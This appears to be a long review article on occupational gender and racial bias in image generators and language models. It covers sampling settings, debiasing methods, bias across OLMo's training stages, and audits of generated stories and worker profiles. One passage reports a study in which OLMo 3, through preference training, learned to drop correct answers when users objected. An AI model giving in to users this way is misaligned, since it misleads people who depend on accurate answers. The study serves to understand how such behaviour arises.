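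The likely cause is that the empty prompt leans towards women, as in the second worked example. A curve fitted to the FLUX.2 results indicates that guidance increases women's share only where it is already above about 63%. For Stable Diffusion 3, the turning point is about 61%. When the team shifted the empty prompt towards men, the turning points moved to 50% and 52%. The difference in amplification between the two sides also shrank, from 8.2 points to 4.7 on FLUX.2 and from 3.8 to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3. This supports the explanation but doesn't account for all of FLUX.2's asymmetry.

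The developers have not published the training data, so the reason the empty prompt leans towards women is unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers may have rebalanced gender during training. If so, their attempt to increase the share of women would have reduced it for many occupations at the guidance scales people normally use. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the turning point is below 50%, which may reflect the male majority in LAION.

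As in Girrbach and colleagues' audit, using the workforce as a baseline can hide a shift towards men. Women make up 50.7% of American photographers, so they count as the majority. If a model draws mostly men and guidance adds more, this appears in the table as a fall in the majority's share.

The turning point may also explain some of the effect of wording. If one neutral prompt for a job starts above the turning point and another below it, guidance pushes their results in opposite directions.

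### The number of steps and added noise

Sampling settings other than the guidance scale also affect bias. *How I Met Your Bias* tested the number of denoising steps and the amount of fresh noise added during sampling. It used the coloured digits and a set of faces in which 95% of the "young" people were women and 95% of the "old" people were men. It measured how often a generated picture had the common pairing, such as a young woman.

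The common pairing appeared less often than in the training data with weak guidance and few steps, and more often with strong guidance. Raising the number of steps also moved the same trained model from below the training share to above it. The researchers suspect that with few steps, early numerical errors push some pictures towards rarer combinations, and later steps then repair their quality.

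They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. Men's share rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the steps increased, while a score for image quality soon levelled off. Each figure is based on at least several hundred pictures, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. They had no estimate of men's share among lawyers in the training data, so they could not tell whether any of these settings amplified the skew or only reduced it less.

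Adding more noise made the common pairing more frequent, although the researchers had expected it to produce more rare combinations. They suggest that most sampling paths lead to the common pairing, so noise is more likely to move a picture onto one of those paths.

That explanation is incomplete, because a picture that landed at random would show the common pairing as often as before. In the standard theory, which Pfrommer and colleagues set out, a sampler can add noise and correct for it without changing the final distribution. The extra bias therefore probably comes from errors in the network's predictions or from the finite number of sampling steps.

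On the digits, noise changed the bias only in the middle of the process, around when the model settled the background colour. The number of steps usually mattered in the small models only if the sampler added noise. In Stable Diffusion it mattered even without noise, so the same mechanism may not explain both results.

### Correcting the shares during sampling

The simplest remedy is to vary the guidance scale as the model generates each picture. Following their three-stage theory, Jin and colleagues kept guidance weak at the start and end and strong in the middle. With ten steps and an average scale of 9, this raised a human-preference score from 0.22 to 0.93 and increased variety. At a scale of 3, where ordinary guidance already worked well, the score fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.86. They did not count the men and women in the pictures, so the effect on stereotypes is unknown.

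Other methods steer pictures towards chosen groups. Friedrich and colleagues' method adds a second push towards a randomly chosen gender. Kim and colleagues tested it at different guidance scales and found that it missed its targets at high ones, because the prompt's guidance was stronger than the push. Combining the method with an altered empty prompt reduced the average miss from 5.4 points to 3.8.

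d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, developed a method that needs only a written description of each group. A small added network predicts what the finished picture will show from the generator's internal activity. The program then assigns each picture in a batch to a group, choosing the assignment that requires the least change overall, and pushes it that way.

They compared it with published results for other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The middle columns below show the distance from equal shares. The last column shows FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ from a reference set (lower is better).

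| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 162 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 99 to 120 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 | 111 to 115 |

Fine-tuning, which retrains the generator, nearly balanced gender in this comparison but made the pictures worse and hardly changed age. DiffLens uses labelled pictures to find and edit the internal features that carry an attribute. It did best on gender and age but much less well on race. Debias Anything had more even results across the three attributes but closed only about two thirds of the gender gap.

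Steering also has side effects. Pushing one set of portraits towards gender balance left every face frontal and centred, and the method needed an additional term to restore some variety. Changing how many people wore glasses also changed the balance of men and women. The method can only steer towards pictures the generator can make, so male nurses remained rare.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) likewise reports that existing methods of this kind often reduce image quality and make images match the prompt less closely. The paper's method adjusts the prompt's numerical representation during denoising, and the paper reports fairer results with competitive image quality.

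All these results can change with the guidance scale, so *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a generator by its largest gap from the target across a set of scales. The paper gives a conservative margin of error for that gap, √(ln(2K/α) / 2N), where K is the number of scales, N is the number of pictures per scale and α is the error probability.

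With five guidance scales, 100 pictures at each and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 16 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 1,060 pictures per scale, or roughly 175,000 for 33 occupations at all five scales. To avoid generating so many, Rahman and colleagues train a small model on recorded denoising steps to predict the shares at each scale. An auditor still has to check its predictions against generated pictures before relying on them.

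## From the Dolma corpus to OLMo: gender and occupation through each stage of training

Language models are trained in several stages, and each stage can change a stereotype. Audits of closed models can test only the finished model and have to compare its output with the workforce or with people's answers. Researchers can test the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models more fully because the developers also released the training text, a corpus called Dolma. The release described in *OLMo* (2024) also includes more than 500 intermediate versions of the first models and tools that show which text a model processed at each step.

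*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) followed the link between gender and occupation from Dolma to the finished OLMo assistant. It expressed the link as a percentage of women in both the corpus and the output, so the two could be compared directly. The LAION-400M study could not make this comparison for CLIP because the model's skew was measured in different units from the data's.

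### Gendered words beside 220 occupations

Dolma holds about three trillion tokens, so the team sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations. In every sentence that named the occupation, they counted male words such as "he" and "husband" and their female counterparts. Only 28 occupations appeared with more female words than male ones. Homemakers had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%. Overall, the share of female words was lower than women's share of the American workforce.

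These counts are rough. "He married a nurse" adds a male word to the count for nurses, although it gives no information about the nurse's gender. If web text mentions men more often in general, men's share also rises for every occupation, whatever people believe about the job.

The base model only continues text, so the team tested it with sentence openings such as "On a typical day, the", followed by an occupation. Thirteen openings were neutral, five were flattering and five were unflattering. The team generated 50 texts for every combination of occupation, opening and decoding setting, using four decoding settings. They did the same with two later versions of the model, generating over three million texts in total. They counted a text as female if all its gendered words were female and as male if all were male, and discarded texts that had both or neither.

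Women's share of each occupation in the base model's output correlated strongly with their share in Dolma, for every prompt and decoding setting. It was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in the corpus, a change the paper calls slight in one place and significant in another. The drop was largest in farming, fishing and forestry, at 15.7 points, while women's share of cleaning jobs rose by 2.7 points.

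Part of the drop may come from counting the corpus and the outputs differently. The corpus figure uses every gendered word, but the output figure uses only texts in which all the gendered words agree. If each text had two gendered words, each independently female 25% of the time, 56% of the texts would be all male and 6% all female, so women's share of the counted texts would be 10%. The real effect must be much smaller, because the gendered words in a short text usually refer to the same person, but it would still lower women's share.

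Decoding may also contribute. Three of the four decoding settings favoured likely words, and a temperature of 0.7 turns a 75 to 25 split between two pronouns into 83 to 17. Thaler and colleagues found that decoding and prompt type explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, and concluded that they hardly matter in practice. However, most of that variation is between occupations. If women's share had a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect explaining 3% of the variation would still typically move it by about 3.5 points.

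### A drop in women's share and a larger skew

The 8.5-point figure is the signed average, across occupations, of women's share in the output minus their share in Dolma. This differs from the usual meaning of bias amplification, as two invented occupations show.

| | Women in the corpus | Women in the output | Change in women's share | Change in distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
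| Engineer | 20% | 10% | −10 points | +10 points |
| Nurse | 70% | 60% | −10 points | −10 points |

The two changes count equally in the signed average, although the model has strengthened one stereotype and weakened the other. This matters little in Dolma, because nearly all the occupations lean towards men, so a drop in women's share usually enlarges the existing majority. It matters more after post-training, when women's share rises in almost every occupation.

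Thaler and colleagues also report that the average distance from an even split was 25 points in Dolma and 35 in the base model. The base model therefore amplified the skew by this measure too. The distance fell to 21 points after fine-tuning and rose back to 25 after preference training. The preference-trained model was as far from an even split as the corpus, but mostly because it wrote about too many women rather than too few.

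The distances for whole sectors need more careful interpretation. In Dolma, cleaning is only 2 points from an even gender split, but one of its four occupations, homemaker, is almost 35 points away. The sector scores therefore probably pool the occupations before measuring the distance, which lets opposite skews cancel out.

### Fine-tuning and preference training in the first OLMo

The two later versions show how post-training changed the model. Developers fine-tuned the first on Tulu, a collection of questions and answers, then trained the second on UltraFeedback, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. The table gives the change in women's share from Dolma, in percentage points.

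| Sector | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Personal care | −5.6 | +3.4 | +18.2 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| All occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The distance scores imply that women's share in architecture and engineering fell from about 19% in Dolma to 12% in the base model, then rose to 70% in the preference-trained model. In construction, it fell from 13% to 7%, then rose to 27%, so men were still the majority.

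The jump from the base model to the fine-tuned one is hard to interpret because the prompts also changed. The base model received unfinished sentences, while the two later versions were asked to describe a person who does the job. Those two versions received the same prompts, so the further rise from 10.5 to 27.1 points is better evidence that training had an effect.

Thaler and colleagues looked for a cause in the tuning data. In Tulu, 39% of the gendered words near occupations were female, which is more balanced than Dolma. In UltraFeedback, the gender imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training pushes a model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones, so it could raise women's share even though both sets favour men.

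That explanation is plausible for preference training, but the Tulu counts fit it less well. Installation and repair was one of the few sectors in Tulu that leaned towards women, at 52%, yet it was the only one in which the fine-tuned model wrote about fewer women than Dolma did. Settling the question would require retraining the model on altered tuning data, which the team did not do.

### Stories from four stages of OLMo 3

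In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied a newer OLMo at more stages. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 after pretraining, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. At each stage they asked for stories of up to 300 words about workers in 15 occupations, with or without a university education. Some prompts stated the worker's gender and others left it open. Repeated sampling at four temperatures produced 9,600 stories for each kind of prompt, or 19,200 in all.

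When the prompt left gender open, another language model judged it from names, pronouns and other cues. On stories with a stated gender, it was correct 90.5% of the time and picked the opposite gender 5.5% of the time. The team chose this method over counting pronouns because many stories were in the first person.

Each stage of post-training raised the odds that the worker was a woman. Odds are the number of women divided by the number of men, so they are 1 for an even split and 4 for 80% women. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The effect on a percentage depends on where it starts:

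| Women in the base model's stories | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

The first rise is the largest. The 95% confidence intervals for the three stages overlap a great deal (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62), so the evidence for the later rises is weaker. The first rise also has the same problem as in the earlier study, because the base model had to continue a story that began "The carpenter is", while the later versions were instructed to write one.

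#### What word counts cannot explain

The fine-tuning data contain about 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones, a surplus of 7.7%. If this surplus carried over directly, it would multiply the odds by about 1.08 rather than 2.31. Mentions of the 15 occupations in the same data referred mostly to men, which would predict a shift in the opposite direction. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither figure explains the shift.

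Training data can also change a model's behaviour without containing any visible example of the change. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, although the training data had no clear case of a model doing this.

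They traced most of the rise to pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one. The large model gave in to users far more often than the small one, and OLMo 3 apparently picked up this difference from answers on other subjects. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced the rate to 0.6%.

A bias toward female characters might pass between models in the same way, if the large model writes about women more often than the small one. Blank and colleagues did not test this. Such a transfer also could not explain the largest rise in women's share, which occurred during fine-tuning, before preference training began.

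#### Less added variety in stories about women

Post-training also changed how much the stories varied. The researchers converted each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far apart stories from the same prompt were. When the prompt named a man, variety rose by 0.99 standard deviations after fine-tuning and was still 0.84 above the base model after reinforcement learning. When it named a woman, the gain was 0.27 after fine-tuning and statistically indistinguishable from zero at the two later stages.

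The base model's stories about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied than its stories about men. By the end of post-training, they were about half a standard deviation less varied. So a model can write about women more often and still produce less varied stories about them.

This result applies only to prompts that state the gender. When the model chose the gender, stories about women gained at least as much variety as stories about men. The wording became more varied for both genders in both settings, so the difference is in the content of the stories.

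### Two base models that lean in opposite directions

The studies find that women's share rises in post-training, but their results differ on where it starts. Women made up a smaller share of the people in the first OLMo base model's writing than in its corpus or the American workforce. OLMo 3's base model gave women a larger share than they have in the workforce for nearly all of the 84 occupations from which Gadhia and colleagues selected their 15, so the choice of occupations is unlikely to explain the difference.

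The corpus is one possible cause, but neither study counted women and men in the newer corpus used to train OLMo 3. Before any official post-training, the developers also trained the base model on 100 billion tokens of extra material, some of it written by other language models. According to Ettinger and colleagues, this material included instruction examples, worked reasoning, and Reddit discussions that GPT-4o mini had turned into multiple-choice questions. If models that favour female characters wrote some of this text, the base model could have learned to do the same. But much of the material concerns mathematics and code, so this is only a guess.

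There is evidence that the training corpus can affect a model's gender stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on different versions of Dolma. Leaving out Reddit weakened the models' gender stereotypes on two standard tests. But these tests don't measure how often a model writes about women, and the results don't explain the difference between the two OLMo models.

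The prompts differ too. Thaler and colleagues used short fragments, while Gadhia and colleagues told the model that the story would fill in missing details, including gender, which may encourage a model to choose a gender deliberately. But asking for a story is not enough by itself. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 XL, an older model without post-training, for the opening of a story about a worker, and it made 82% of the main characters men.

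The two studies also identified gender differently. The first used word lists and discarded mixed texts, while the second used a language model that could also infer gender from names. A first-person story about "Maria" would count in the second study but might not in the first. The 5.5% error rate on stories with a stated gender suggests that misreadings alone are too rare to turn a large male majority into a female one.

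Thaler and colleagues tested variations in wording and decoding within their own method, and Gadhia and colleagues tested different temperatures. Neither team gave both base models the same prompts and classified the answers in the same way. Doing so would separate the effect of the models from the effect of the methods. If the results still differed, OLMo 3's published intermediate versions would show whether the difference appeared before or after the extra material.

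### When the average moves and the order stays

Women's overall share can rise while stereotypes about occupations remain. In the table of odds above, an occupation that starts at 10% women moves closer to an even split, while one that starts at 80% moves further away, and the ranking of occupations by women's share stays the same. A developer could bring the overall average to 50% this way while the model still made nearly all mechanics men and nearly all nurses women.

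Gadhia and colleagues' odds ratios cannot show whether this happened, because their calculation gives every occupation the same ratio at each stage. Their separate figures for each occupation are better evidence, and they show that the jobs men dominate remained the least likely to go to a woman. The differences between occupations are far larger than the effect of post-training. If half of artists were women in the base model, the study's estimates would make 0.6% of carpenters and 89% of secretaries women. After all three stages of post-training, still only about 2% of carpenters would be women.

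The order was less stable in the first OLMo. Women's share of science jobs rose from about 26% in Dolma to about 80% after preference training, level with their share of personal care jobs, which had been 58% in Dolma. The correlation with the corpus fell to a low-to-moderate level. The most persistent stereotype was in construction and repair jobs, which still went mostly to men.

Finished models from other developers show a similar combination. Chen and colleagues asked ten of them for stories about 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations and men in only five, so the average had moved away from the stereotype. But all ten models still ranked the occupations by stereotype, matching people's ratings of how masculine each job seemed more closely than the gender makeup of the American workforce.

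Yahia and colleagues measured stereotyping from sentence probabilities rather than generated stories. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences, such as one that calls people from Italy lazy and one that calls them diligent. Across more than 780 versions of several models, the preference for stereotyped sentences appeared early in pretraining. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, it rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining. The preferences were stronger for words that often occurred together in the corpus, and this correlation changed little in later stages.

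This is consistent with the rise in female characters. Each pair of sentences describes the same group with two different words, so a general increase in women would hardly affect the score, which comes closer to measuring the ordering than the average.

They also tested whether post-training had replaced the internal basis of these preferences or left it intact. In three small models, they added noise to the word for the group, which weakened the preference. They then restored the original activity at one point inside the model and measured how much of the preference returned. Activity copied from the base model worked about as well in the post-trained version as that version's own activity, and the reverse was also true. This is good evidence that the two versions represent the stereotypes in much the same way.

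Yahia and colleagues infer that effective remedies have to intervene during pretraining. Their results don't establish this, because they tested ordinary assistants, not models fine-tuned specifically to weaken these associations. The results do suggest that general post-training is unlikely to remove the associations as a side effect, even when it adds many more women to the stories.

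## Invented workers and animal characters: judging fairness when there is no correct answer

Fairness tests such as equalised odds need a correct answer, and a request for a story about an engineer has none. A single story about one person cannot have unfair proportions either, because its cast is always 100% one group. Researchers who study generated text therefore judge many outputs together against a target they have to choose, and they disagree about which target is right.

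### Tests without a correct answer

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues more broadly that no general-purpose language model can meet the formal standards that researchers developed for narrow programs. One standard is to hide gender and race from the program. That can work for a table with a column for gender, but a language model learns from ordinary prose, where names and pronouns carry the same information. The same model also assesses résumés, drafts emails and answers general questions, and each use may call for a different standard. This is a good argument against certifying a model as fair in general, but researchers can still test one kind of request against one stated target.

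For such a test, the auditor samples many outputs per prompt, sorts the characters into groups and measures how far the shares are from the target:

distance = ½ × Σ |output share − target share|

This is the smallest fraction of outputs that would have to change group to reach the target. It doesn't show whether the model has made the majority larger or smaller. If the target is 80% women, outputs with 95% and 65% women are both 15 points away. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs are spread across groups, separates the two cases:

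H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is each group's share. With two groups, H is 0 if every output shows the same group and 1 if the split is even. It is 0.72 for the 80% target, 0.29 for the output with 95% women and 0.93 for the one with 65%. But entropy is the same whichever group is in the majority, so an auditor needs both measures. Neither measures how the text portrays people, which takes a separate test.

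### A profile for every occupation

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, used this approach to audit GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium. They asked each model for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a biography. Every request ran in a separate session, so that a model could not balance one profile against the last. The team generated 10,000 profiles per occupation with each model, or 1,000 with DeepSeek, and compared them with US labour statistics for 2023. They give the total as more than 1.5 million, although these numbers multiply to about 1.27 million.

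#### Shift and exaggeration

A model can depart from the workforce by adding or removing women in every occupation, which is a shift. It can also widen the differences between occupations, which is exaggeration. To separate the two, the team fitted a curve:

log-odds of a woman = α + β × (women's share of the workforce − 0.36)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means an even split. The intercept, α, gives the shift in the median occupation, where women make up 36% of the workers. The slope, β, shows how quickly women's share of the profiles rises from one occupation to the next.

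For the four models together, α is −0.85, which corresponds to 30% women, or 6.1 percentage points too few. The slope is 13.26. In an occupation that is 10% women, the log-odds are −0.85 + 13.26 × (0.10 − 0.36) = −4.30. Women are therefore about 1% of the profiles in that occupation, and over 99% in one that is 90% women. A model that matched the workforce would need a slope of only about 5.5 between those two points, because its log-odds would rise from −2.2 to 2.2 over 80 percentage points.

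The team also reports the exaggeration as a "slope deviation" of +0.17, which is on a different scale. Reading it as a log-odds slope of 1.17 would give 6% and 92% for the same two occupations, a much milder exaggeration than the fitted curve shows. The slope deviation is also insensitive to large differences in the log-odds slope. DeepSeek's log-odds slope is almost twice GPT-4's, but its slope deviation is +0.19, compared with +0.17 for GPT-4. The slope deviation probably measures the average rise in percentage points across all the occupations, which cannot go much higher once the curve runs from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

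The same calculation for each model gives these shares of women in the profiles:

| Women in the workforce | 10% | 36% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2% | 47% | 88% | over 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | under 1% | 45% | 97% | over 99% |
| Mistral Medium | under 1% | 43% | 92% | over 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6% | 28% | 51% | 94% |
| All four together | 1% | 30% | 73% | over 99% |

The pooled shift of −6.1 points summarizes this table poorly. In the median occupation, three of the four models overrepresented women by 7 to 11 points relative to their actual share of workers, and only Gemini underrepresented them. Even on the pooled curve, women make up 73% of the profiles in an evenly split occupation. This is how van der Linden and colleagues can report too few women at the median and, elsewhere in the same paper, too many on average.

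Gemini's result also depends on the choice of regression. These figures come from a regression that gives less weight to occupations far from the general pattern. An ordinary regression puts Gemini at 37% women in the median occupation, which is almost exactly right, with a slope of 4.7, so its exaggeration disappears. The other three models still have slopes of about 10 to 12. The evidence for exaggeration is therefore strong for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral but weak for Gemini.

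#### The modal worker

The paper's title refers to the mode, the most common value in a set. For most combinations of model and occupation, nearly all the profiles had the same gender. On the pooled curve, an occupation that is 10% women has an entropy of 0.47 in the workforce but only about 0.10 in the profiles.

The cause may lie partly in how a model turns probabilities into text, since every profile came from the model's default settings. But van der Linden and colleagues used only one prompt and did not vary the temperature. They suggest comparing requests for "a typical" engineer and "a random" engineer, which would help show whether a model lacks a varied picture of engineers or answers an open request with the most common kind.

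#### Race and overlapping labels

With four racial and ethnic groups, the maximum entropy is 2, and the profiles were again more concentrated than the workforce. Gemini's profiles were spread more evenly across groups than the other models' profiles, but they were still stereotyped for housekeepers and cooks. All four models made nearly every housekeeper Hispanic.

The table shows the difference from the workforce in percentage points. The last column uses the occupation in which each group has its median share.

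| Group | Average over occupations and models | Range across models at the median |
|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −44 (Gemini) to −18 (DeepSeek) |
| Black | −9 | about −11 in all four |
| Hispanic | +17 | −0.5 (DeepSeek) to +12.5 (Mistral) |
| Asian | +12 | −4 (Mistral) to +13 (Gemini) |

The result for Black workers is the most consistent. In an occupation where they are about 11% of the workforce, they make up only 0.3% of the profiles on the pooled curve. They appear in larger numbers only in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver. On the team's slope measure this counts as a reduction in stereotyping, because the curve stays close to zero across most occupations, but the team points out that Black workers have been nearly erased.

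The models produced too many Asian workers on average. In the median occupation, however, three of the four produced slightly too few, so their surplus must come from occupations where Asian workers are already common.

The shortfall of White workers is partly due to labelling. The labour statistics count a worker who is both Hispanic and White in both groups. The prompt also allowed several labels, but the models used more than one in fewer than 1% of profiles. Suppose 60 of 100 workers are White and not Hispanic, 20 are both, 12 are Black and 8 are Asian. The official statistics would report 80% White. If a model gave each of the same people one label, and labelled those 20 Hispanic, only 60% would be White, an apparent shortfall of 20 points. The team notes this mismatch in an appendix, and it could account for a good part of the 31-point shortfall. It cannot explain the shortfall of Black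 workers, because few of them are also Hispanic in the official statistics.

### Bears, cats and an ungendered "it"

Labour statistics offer at least one possible target for invented workers. There are no such statistics for animal characters, so Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, compared language models with people who had completed almost the same story.

Their prompt began "... and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving," and asked for up to three sentences. They used seven animals, four settings and six models at up to three temperatures each, and generated 50 stories for every combination, or 23,800 in total. A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal. Its labels agreed closely with the team's own on a sample of 200 stories.

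The human answers came from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), an earlier project by Walsh and journalists that also counted the animal characters in about 300 popular children's books. About 1,300 people completed the story, all with the river as the setting.

| | Neutral or no pronoun | He | She | "He" among gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
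| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| All models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 92% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |
| Children's books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 68% |

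Just over half of the 513 female animals were cats. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories and dogs in 19. Stories set in a kitchen, which the team chose partly for its domestic associations, had no more female animals than stories set on a farm.

#### Is this amplification?

Whether the models amplified the stereotype depends on how one treats the gender-neutral stories. Only the river stories allow a fair comparison, because people saw no other setting. In those stories, the models wrote "he" less often than people did, 31.6% compared with 39.8%, which is not amplification. The gap between "he" and "she" was about the same, at 29 points for the models and 26 for people. But among animals given a gender, the male share was 92% for the models and 75% for people, which is amplification relative to people's answers.

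The last comparison best describes what readers see when a character has a gender. It also favours Finkley and colleagues' argument the most, because it leaves out two thirds of the models' stories. The clearest difference is in the share of female characters, which was 13.4% for people and 2.8% for models. Finkley and colleagues say that models were six times less likely than people to make an animal female, but that figure combines all four settings. For the river setting alone, the figure is a little under five.

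None of this shows amplification relative to the training data, because nobody counted the animals in these models' corpora. The human baseline is also limited, because the respondents were volunteers who followed a data-journalism site, and more women than men answered. They also read an introduction about a study of "our predictive tendencies", which the models were not given.

#### The authors' hypothesis about neutrality

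Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral language to avoid gender bias, and that this has displaced female characters while leaving many male ones. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls this "our hypothesis" and says that outsiders can only probe these models, which are largely proprietary.

The results only partly fit the hypothesis. Mistral was very neutral and almost never wrote "she", as the hypothesis would predict. But OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, and 78% of its gendered animals were male, close to the human figure. GPT-5.1 had the strongest male bias and was less neutral than people. The team also chose animals partly because they expected developers had not tuned their models for such stories. A general tendency to avoid gender could still have carried over from stories about people, but the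 study offers no direct evidence of that.

Ordinary English usage is another possible explanation. People often call an animal "it", and the models did so more than the respondents, who more often repeated the animal's name. OLMo 3's intermediate versions are public, so a researcher could give each one the same prompt. The post-training hypothesis would be much better supported if neutral stories became more common during post-training while female animals disappeared.

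### Opposite results from the same model

GPT-4o wrote "she" for 2.8% of the animals, but Chen and colleagues count it among the ten models that over-produce women in stories about workers. On average, men's share of its workers was 19 percentage points below their share of the American workforce, and the other nine models fell short by 14 to 29 points. OLMo 3 shows a similar contrast, since post-training made its workers more likely to be women. The models therefore do not simply favour one gender, and much of the conflict must come from the form of the request.

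Chen and colleagues asked for "a story opening and setting, including the full name of the main character". They classified the characters by their names and left out only those whose names were split almost exactly evenly between men and women. Since most first names signal a gender, a neutral character was nearly impossible. Their stories also averaged about 1,400 words, and gender is harder to avoid at that length than in three sentences about a bear, where a writer can easily use "the bear" or "it". A writer also can't call an engineer "it".

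This difference can explain only part of the gap. If the models had been forced to give every animal a gender, and had made all the neutral ones female, 60% of GPT-4o's animals would have been female, but only 35% of GPT-5.1's and 37% of Gemini 2.5's. So at least for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, removing the neutral option could not produce a female majority. These two models seem to treat animals differently from workers, perhaps because writers often use "he" for a bear, or because developers have paid more attention to stories about doctors and nurses.

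A direct test would give one model both kinds of character in both forms, including a bear with a full name in a long story and an unnamed engineer in three sentences. None of the three studies did this.

The worker profiles fall between the other two. They also required a name, and in the median occupation three of the four models produced a larger share of women than the workforce has, though the models greatly exaggerated the differences between occupations. Chen and colleagues found the same combination, and the ranking of occupations by share of women was closer to people's stereotypes than to the workforce. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 with people's ratings of the jobs and from 0.34 to 0.66 with the workforce.

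For some models the difference was small, such as 0.57 versus 0.54 for GPT-4o. The labour statistics also combine some jobs that the ratings separate, such as writer and author, which may lower the models' measured agreement with the workforce data. The evidence that models follow both stereotypes and statistics is therefore stronger than the evidence that they follow stereotypes more closely.

### Who appears and how the text describes them

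A model could meet any target for the number of women and still describe them in stereotyped ways. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked models for profiles and biographies of workers without specifying a gender. Women outnumbered men across occupations, but the words that distinguished the women's texts from the men's still reflected familiar stereotypes. The researchers warn that simply adding women may therefore spread more of the harmful descriptions.

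Characters may also be included but limited to weaker roles. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases* reports on 500,000 texts that five older models, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2, generated from prompts that did not specify the characters' identities. The models were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to omit or subordinate characters from minority groups than to give them a leading or powerful role. This figure combines omission and subordination, which may need different remedies.

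A researcher can isolate how a model describes characters by fixing the gender in the prompt. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a son or a daughter, keeping the narrator and the family's country of origin the same. They kept 62,873 stories and counted words from published lists of agency words, which concern achieving and deciding, and communion words, which concern caring and belonging.

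| Type of word | Stories for sons compared with daughters |
|---|---|
| Assertiveness | +18.9% |
| Ability | +13.0% |
| Agency | +8.5% |
| Family | −3.7% |
| Communion | −6.7% |
| Sociability | −14.4% |

In the sons' stories, agency words rose relative to communion words in all 15 models with enough data, and the difference was statistically clear in 14. Agency words rose from about 32 to 35 per thousand, which is roughly one extra word in every two stories of this length. A parent would not notice this in one night's story, but it could add up over many.

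The word counts cover every character in a story, not just the hero, and don't show whether a brave princess rescues somebody or is rescued. Muthukumarana and colleagues had three reviewers read 50 matched pairs. The reviewers agreed with one another, but their ratings matched the word counts better for some traits than for others. The whole collection contained only 320 career words, too few to support a conclusion.

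This test needs no outside statistics because it compares the daughters' stories with the sons'. It does assume that the two should be alike when the parent has said nothing else about the child. This assumption is also a target, though fewer people would dispute it than a quota for engineers.

### The dispute over targets

Text can pass a test of equal treatment and still misrepresent the groups it describes. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o mini for profiles of people and gave only a name as a clue to gender. The model made 99.8% of the men and 100% of the women politically liberal.

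#### Matching the world

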